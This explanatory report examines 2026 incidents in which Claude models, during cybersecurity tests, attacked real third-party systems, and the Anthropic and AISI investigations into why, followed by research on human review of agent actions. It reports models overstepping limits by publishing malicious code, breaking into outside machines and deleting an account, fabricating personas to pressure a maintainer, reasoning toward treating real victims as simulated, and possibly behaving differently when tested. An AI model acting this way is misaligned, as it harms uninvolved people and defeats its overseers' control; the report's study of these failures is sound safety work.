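In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tried to explain why Claude models had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Both could read the models' full reasoning and rerun the models as often as they liked, which is far more access than most auditors can expect. Still, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation within six weeks, and neither organisation could establish what the models had believed.

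### The incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. In these tests, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated network. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
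- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and in the worst it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated system nearby, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine.

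AISI's incident occurred during its own test, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

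Hardly any of the people affected had agreed to take part in a test, so these were critical actions even where little damage followed.

### Finding the runs

Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose any incidents quickly, it left the search to an AI agent. The search found three of the incidents, which Anthropic announced on July 30, but missed transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and among them it found the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

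Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of sub-agents. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched around 40,000 transcripts from its own past tests.

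Anthropic's second search is much more reassuring than its first, because it didn't depend on anyone's judgment about which tests could have reached the internet. But finding four known incidents again is a weak check on how many others it might have missed. If the search detected each incident with probability $q$, the lowest value of $q$ still compatible with four successes out of four, at 95% confidence, satisfies

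$$q^4 = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx 0.47.$$

A search that missed half of all such incidents could have produced this result. Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting made-up incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

### The July account and its revision

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this explanation, writing that Mythos 5 had acted "believing it was part of a simulation". The evidence was that the model regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought.

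On September 9, Anthropic revised this account. The company now thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also conceded that Claude's own statements had not been enough evidence for firm conclusions about Claude's beliefs.

AISI had been more careful, saying in its August report that it couldn't yet be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

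The two explanations call for different fixes. If the models made an honest mistake about where they were, cutting off their internet access and writing clearer instructions would mostly solve the problem. If they tend to interpret evidence in whatever way lets them finish the task, the same thing could happen wherever the instructions are unclear.

### What the models wrote

Anthropic first tested the July account by comparing how Mythos 5 interpreted its evidence during the incident with how it interpreted the same evidence out of context. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated only three pieces of evidence, or about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% of the evidence as part of a simulation and didn't address whether the remaining 27% was real or simulated. The researchers then showed each tool result on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified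 79% of the results as signs of a real system.

The internal research model showed a smaller gap. It spent about 50,000 tokens deliberating over whether its internet was real, and treated 31% of the evidence from that period as real, compared with 66% for fresh copies. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model again concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

These comparisons show that the models could interpret the evidence correctly. They don't fully establish bias, because context can legitimately change what a piece of evidence means. The instructions said there was no internet access, and a model that trusts its instructions should be slower to accept signs of a real connection. That defence gets weaker as the signs accumulate, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the connection was real. In five places in its reasoning, it noted that the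 next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. None of those steps was harmful in itself, but the remarks suggest that its plan didn't depend much on which was true.

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users. It assumed the site was part of the exercise because the site was reachable and had the right name.

Anthropic acknowledges that a model may not write down everything that affects its actions. Misleading reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

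### What they said when asked

The researchers also cut the transcripts at chosen points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share had fallen to around 15% by action 250 of about 1,880, and was close to zero by the time the model published the software, at about action 1,400. Late in the run, the harness replaced the older part of the model's input with a summary, and the share rose again to about 40%. The model's own accumulated text seems to have made it more certain that nothing was real.

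Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 said that it had authorisation to access the company's system. When asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the authorisation didn't. This shows that the model could work out the right answer when asked, but not that it had done so before the attack, and a pointed question can produce a concession by itself. Anthropic found that the wording made a large difference. A general question such as "What's going on?" often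 got a different answer from a direct one about the real internet.

### What happened when the evidence changed

Resampling experiments test causes more directly. The researchers chose a point in a transcript, edited the model's context, and ran the model from there many times. If the July account were right, the models should have attacked less often as evidence that their targets were real grew stronger.

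| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added technical signs that the internet was real | Went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before |
| Mythos 5 | Also stated outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never went ahead by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a business several years old | Acted on the real site in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
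| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice from the site forbidding access | Acted on the site in 23% of runs, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a forceful note from the operator forbidding access | Left the site alone in every run |
| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | Stopped in 0% of runs, compared with 5.5% before |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Stopped in every run |

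The technical signs made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that the target might be real. When it was about to commit to its plan, the share of runs in which it raised this possibility in its reasoning rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead just as often. This is strong evidence against the simple version of the July account, in which the model attacked because it thought nobody real was there. A weaker version is still tenable, because the model did stop when a single line left no doubt that the target was real. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

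The Opus 4.7 result is the clearest of the set. The model's conduct depended on whether it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the target was real. A company that had read only the July account might have tried to make its test environments look more obviously real or fake, which would not have helped with this model. Opus 4.7 needed to be told explicitly which systems were off limits, and none of the original instructions did that.

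The internal research model shows how misleading a single run can be. An auditor who read only the transcript would reasonably conclude that the model backs off once it recognises a real company. When the researchers reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The name did matter, since the rate fell to zero without it, but the original run had been lucky. If every further stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had an even chance of stopping after about 12 stretches:

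$$1 - (1-0.055)^{12} \approx 0.49.$$

But if its decisions are strongly correlated, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

Another edit suggests that the internal research model kept going partly because it had no way to stop. When the edited instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

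Anthropic also tested whether the models were continuing mainly because they had already started. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The decline matters for anyone who relies on standing instructions to control an agent over hundreds of steps.

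These experiments also have limits. Another Claude model made up the tool results in the reruns, so the environment wasn't quite the same. The transcripts still contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it. And AI models graded most of the outputs, because there were too many for people to check. Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, since researchers have the most experience with them, but that ranking seems backwards for finding out what caused an action. The written reasoning misled Anthropic in July. A rerun doesn't rely on the model to report its own reasons, and grading errors matter less when the same grader judges both the edited and the unedited runs.

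### What the activations added

The weakest evidence came from the model's internal activations. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, and a second tool that scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. When Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, activity linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of passages. For 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning described the environment as simulated, an autoencoder description indicated that the environment was real.

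Autoencoder descriptions often contain false statements, so some of those 44 are probably noise. Anthropic reports no matched comparison for that figure. It also looked for descriptions of the model "building a justification for continuing" and found stable ones in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so these descriptions may only restate the text.

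For the internal research model, such signs appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on, but in none in which it acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. If this comparison used only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, it is weak evidence of a difference, because a 5% rate would produce no cases among 15 answers about half the time.

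When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it wrote in the accompanying safety document that internal analyses indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. Anthropic was less confident after studying a real case in depth, and called the internal evidence inconclusive by itself.

### Comparing actions with answers

AISI published its own analysis on October 23. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used the summary from which an agent resumes when its input has grown too long. An auditor can change what the agent "remembers" by editing that one document.

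The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful code. The model had called real people "personas" in this summary, so the researchers first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then prepared 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that no one in the exercise used the project's software, and that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets. They added between 0 and 16 of these to the summary. In some runs with each edited summary, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment. In others, the researchers asked it whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope.

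With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. The team then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The samples are small, so even if all 25 runs at one setting ended in an attack, the true rate could be as low as 89%. The prohibition helped a great deal, since 22 of 25 runs stopped, but the true attack rate with it could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition also appeared in a summary that still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model received contradictory instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would normally put a rule like this in the main instructions.

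Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would hurt real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

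The answer to the question and the attack came from separate runs of the model with the same starting point, and the attacking run may never have considered the question. The gap therefore does not establish that the model knew the act was wrong and did it anyway. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. An auditor reading the other runs would have found no sign that the model had weighed the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training models to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

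Some runs can't be read so charitably. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent in the original incident as writing, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," while it continued the attack.

If a company asked the storage agent whether it should ever delete the only copy of a medical record, the agent would almost certainly answer correctly. But that answer, like a written refusal, would be a poor predictor of what the agent would do.

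### A hundred other scenarios

To find out whether the incident was isolated, AISI wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises with the help of an automated pipeline. Each model began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise, and the researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
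|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A low attack rate can have different causes. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, their reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or out of scope. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning mostly described practical obstacles, so they might attack more often if attacking were easier, including GPT-5.5, whose rate was zero.

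Reasoning about real-world harm was more common here than in the replayed incident, appearing in 40% of Mythos 5's attacking runs and 99% of GPT-6 Astra's. But GPT-6 Astra also correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may act differently on the real internet.

The newer Claude models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. AISI says its data can't separate the two explanations. That seems right for the 100 scenarios, since a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when tested would produce the same results.

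The rates also depend heavily on the setup. Anthropic built its own simulated exercises, in which an automated tester tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. In the other evaluation, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%. Some of the difference is because Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct, such as faking an identity. Mythos 5 was the worst in both sets of tests, but a company could not use the rates from either to predict how an agent will behave in its own systems.

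### Whether "motivated reasoning" is a fair description

Järviniemi and colleagues say that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", while Anthropic uses the milder term "biased reasoning". AISI bases its claim on the quality of the model's arguments. The researchers listed 15 types of justification they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, for instance, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project meant for AI coding tools. Many human programmers use such tools, so the file is no evidence of a simulated person. In 17% of answers, it used the circular argument that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on a third party, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

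These errors suggest more than carelessness. Mythos 5 made them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The errors also all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the new evidence didn't support this. Another model judged that the evidence counted against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and supported a connection in only one run.

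One can object to describing a model's actions in terms of intent. A motive ordinarily belongs to a person, who may be aware of it. Saying that a model "wanted" to believe its victims were simulated suggests a mind that half knows the truth and avoids it, and nobody has shown that a language model has anything like this. The wording can also shift blame away from the people who trained the model, gave it an impossible task and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

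Two less dramatic explanations probably also played a part. Many training environments really are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Language models also tend to continue in the direction of what they have already written, as the fading effect of the scope reminders suggests. But a general assumption of simulation doesn't explain why fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the same evidence to be real. It also doesn't explain the internal research model's behavior when the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence of a real system. The model read the evidence correctly and left that target alone, but in every run it then began looking for another target that might be simulated.

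"Motivated reasoning" is therefore a fair description of a pattern in which a model's conclusions depend partly on whether they allow it to finish the task, but not if the term implies a hidden wish or a plan to deceive. An auditor can avoid that implication by reporting what the action depended on, such as "The model went ahead unless it was explicitly told that the system was real." Other people can test that claim, and it is more useful than the label to whoever has to prevent the next incident.

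### What remained unknown, and what the answers cost

The reruns showed much about what would have stopped each model, but not why Mythos 5 was so much worse than related models. Anthropic searched its training records and did not identify a single root cause, though it found mild forms of biased reasoning that didn't become more common as training went on.

The investigation found that one likely contributor to the model's biased reasoning was the omission of training exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of these exercises and one without. It released the one without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. The researchers later took a copy from partway through training and trained it with a wider set of such exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning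 was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. This experiment helps explain why the model was disposed to decide as it did, while the reruns show which facts the decision depended on.

Few outside auditors could have done this work. Anthropic's September assessment has 22 authors, who needed the model's weights and training records as well as the transcripts. AISI had neither the weights nor detailed information about training, and says its explanations of the cause are therefore indirect. It still ran 2,250 simulated continuations of the incident across ten models, and 3,300 runs of the other scenarios. The two organisations had to agree on terms before a small number of researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts.

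AISI also needed the models' full chain of thought, because many customers see only a summary that another model writes. In AISI's replays, 15% to 45% of the summarised transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the model writing the summary. An auditor with only the summaries could easily conclude that the agent had objected to an attack it had in fact planned.

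A narrower question can take much less work. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an edit changes the rate of an action from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

reruns with the edit and as many without it. For an effect as large as the notice forbidding access had on Opus 4.7, which cut the rate from 69% to 23%, that comes to about 15 reruns each. For one as small as the company name had on the internal research model, it comes to about 135. The storage company could afford either, if it could still rerun the agent at all.

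Both accounts come from organisations with something at stake, since Anthropic built the model and AISI ran a test with open internet access. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate review for METR based only on that report, so it neither confirms nor corrects the two organisations' accounts of these incidents.

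## Whether human reviewers can use the explanations

Someone who approves an agent's actions as part of routine work has far less time and information than the researchers who investigated the Claude incidents, perhaps a few seconds and whatever is on the screen. Even a faithful explanation doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't read it, can't follow it or finds it too convincing.

### What a usable explanation lets a reviewer do

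An explanation is usable if it helps a reviewer predict the system's next decision, catch its errors or contest the outcome. It can help with one of these without helping with the others. Suppose an approval screen told the storage manager, "The agent deletes volumes that nobody has read for six months." The manager could predict the next deletion almost perfectly, but wouldn't learn that one of the volumes held the only copy of some medical records. To contest the deletion, the former patient needs to know that the agent treated "unread" as "unused", which is a step someone can dispute.

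*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) argues that users' behaviour, rather than designers' intuitions, should settle what counts as interpretable. The main experiments measure whether people can predict a system or catch its errors. There is much less evidence on whether explanations help the people a system has harmed.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

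Trust is an attitude, the confidence someone has in a system. Reliance is what they do with its output. A company should want appropriate reliance, in which people accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, set out the possibilities:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
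|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **System is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

They measure overreliance only on the cases the system gets wrong:

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}.$$

The denominator matters a great deal when errors are rare. If 99 of 100 proposed deletions are fine, a manager who approves them all without looking is right 99% of the time but has an overreliance of 100%, because they approved the only bad one.

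One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it. EU law expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of this bias. A reviewer can also rely too much on a system because they look carefully but don't understand what they see.

### Clear models and missed errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. Some people saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, for example, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone got the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

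In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's, even on ordinary apartments, where following the model would have made them more accurate.

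The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants and lower prices.

The likely reason is that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd layout. When 800 more people did a similar task, some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Telling reviewers on an approval screen that "no other copy of this volume exists" may therefore help them more than explaining how the agent ranks volumes. But someone has to know what is unusual to write such a warning. The researchers had picked the odd apartments themselves, whereas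 the storage company had forgotten what was on the disk.

### Explanations that persuade

Many earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their scores. In one study, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone scored 87%.

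Bansal's team used AI systems about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that most influenced the recommendation.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89%, so each made up for some of the other's mistakes. With explanations, they reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on either of the other tasks.

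The average was flat because explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people. Explanations written by a human expert were not significantly more helpful than the AI's own.

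The researchers also tried showing people the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then deferred to the AI less on those questions, but their accuracy didn't improve. It is apparently easier to make reviewers doubt the AI than to give them the information they need to reach the right answer. For example, a storage manager who reads the case against a deletion may hesitate but still not know what is on the disk.

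### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a more hopeful account, in which people decide, not necessarily consciously, whether checking is worth the effort. In a simple version, a reviewer checks when

$$c < p \times b,$$

where $c$ is the cost of checking, $p$ is the chance that the system is wrong and $b$ is what the reviewer gains by catching the error. An explanation then reduces overreliance only if it makes checking cheaper. Many of the explanations in earlier experiments took about as much effort to check as doing the task from scratch.

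To test this, the researchers ran five studies in which a total of 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's proposed path, highlighted on the maze. It made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, where finding the way alone was hard. Written directions ("left, up, right") were tedious to follow and didn't help. Paying people 50 cents for a correct answer instead of one cent also made them less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

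Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In one version, the path turned blue from that point on, and the 15 people who used it never accepted a wrong answer. The group is small, but the result suggests that people don't accept an error they can see.

An agent's errors are rarely this visible. The storage agent's statement that the volume appeared unused has no obvious flaw like a line through a wall, because the mistake is something the agent left out. Requiring the agent to list other copies would make this mistake easier to see, because a reviewer would be likely to notice an empty list.

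The formula also suggests why reviewers of critical actions may skip checks even when they are acting sensibly from their own point of view. If a check takes 15 minutes and one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, checking is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than 250 hours of the reviewer's time. It may well be worth that much to the patient. But the harm from a critical action often falls on someone other than the reviewer, so $b$ is smaller for the reviewer than for the people at risk, unless the employer makes up the difference.

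Companies can force people to think harder, for instance by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice. Participants did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction may be a poor basis for choosing an approval screen.

### Averages over many experiments

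Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by how much individual scores vary:

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

People with AI help did considerably better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$). Explanations made no significant difference.

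It mattered much more whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse ($g = -0.54$). In one experiment the paper cites, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With the same set-up, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well also know when to overrule the AI. If that's right, the storage company should have its deletions reviewed by someone who knows about the clinics rather than by whoever is on duty.

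In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better overall than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.35$, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). This time, though, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

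That is modest evidence in favour of explanations. The analysis was exploratory, and studies that include explanations may differ in other ways from those that don't. More importantly, a gain over people alone doesn't show that people relied on the AI appropriately. Bansal's team pointed out that people can get the same gain by deferring more often to a system that outperforms them.

### People supervising agents

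In most of these experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the decision. With agents, the person usually answers repeated requests while doing something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 3% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented to them, which is more telling. A plan arrives at a natural pause and describes the agent's goal, while a permission prompt often shows only a command.

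Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. In each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. They rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, another AI model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

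Anthropic had an interest in these results because it used them to justify a change to its product. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated reviewer by default instead of asking the user each time. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where destroying a database would not have harmed them, so people may do better with their own files. But the drop over a session fits older research, summarised in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it.

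Approval prompts can leave out what users need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't told the user enough, typically because it showed a command rather than its effect on their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

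Clearer prompts don't solve everything. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, all described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the actions an AI model referred to them, and the model let the rest through. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

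| Who decided | Prompts per person | Share of unrequested actions approved when shown | Share of unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| An AI model, then the participant | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The rules gave the weakest protection because people rarely used them to decide anything. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and, when asked, approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. They still felt as much in control as the other groups.

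The middle row is just as discouraging. The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions and only three legitimate ones to these people, so most of what they saw deserved suspicion. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the group that decided everything, and still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since a person may welcome an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The stakes were also imaginary, and Yan later added people only to the group with rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. But in every group, people allowed the timesheet to be permanently deleted in at least 35% of cases.

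### Explanations of a power-grid agent

If reviewers lack the time to inspect an agent's actions, a company might have a second model explain them. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this arrangement on a simulated agent that tracked German electricity demand and adjusted generation. At each step, a language model (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or a Gemini model) received the agent's estimate of demand, the latest reading and the action, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for the operator.

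The agent received corrupted readings for ten steps, and its estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from that period contained a warning, and one described the agent's response as "routine". The explanations were faithful in a narrow sense, because they correctly reported the agent's estimates and actions, but they gave the operator no reason to doubt the agent.

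For each model, the researchers also picked 20 steps at which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction, although its own planning method ranked an opposite move higher. GPT-4o and Claude each justified the wrong action in 16 of the 20 cases, and Gemini in 19, but the samples are too small to show that one model was worse than another. The explanations used correct figures to present a mistake as caution about costs or as a way to smooth out demand.

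These results are weaker than they first appear. Raval and colleagues asked the models why the agent had chosen its action and told them to focus on practical implications rather than the mathematics, so justifications were to be expected. They acknowledge this, and say they can't rule out that the 20 cases were unrepresentative. They also didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected the drift. If it would have missed the drift too, the explanations' failure to mention it reveals little about language models. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and no human operators took part, so the study can't show that anyone would have been misled.

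It does show that asking a model to explain an action can be a poor way to get it to check that action. A model told to explain the storage deletion might accurately write, "The agent removed a volume that had been idle for seven months to reduce costs." Raval and colleagues suggest instead asking the model whether the action was justified or having it compare the action with the next-best option, but they didn't test either idea.

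### Twenty-five hours of review a day

Careful review also takes more time than most companies have. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 1% of them are critical, and a proper review of each takes 15 minutes:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 15 \text{ minutes} = 1{,}500 \text{ minutes} = 25 \text{ hours}.$$

If one person can concentrate on reviewing for five hours a day, the company needs five reviewers every day. At the pace of Yan's participants, 8 seconds per decision, one person could review all 100 critical actions in about 13 minutes, and the company could just as truthfully report that a human reviews every critical action.

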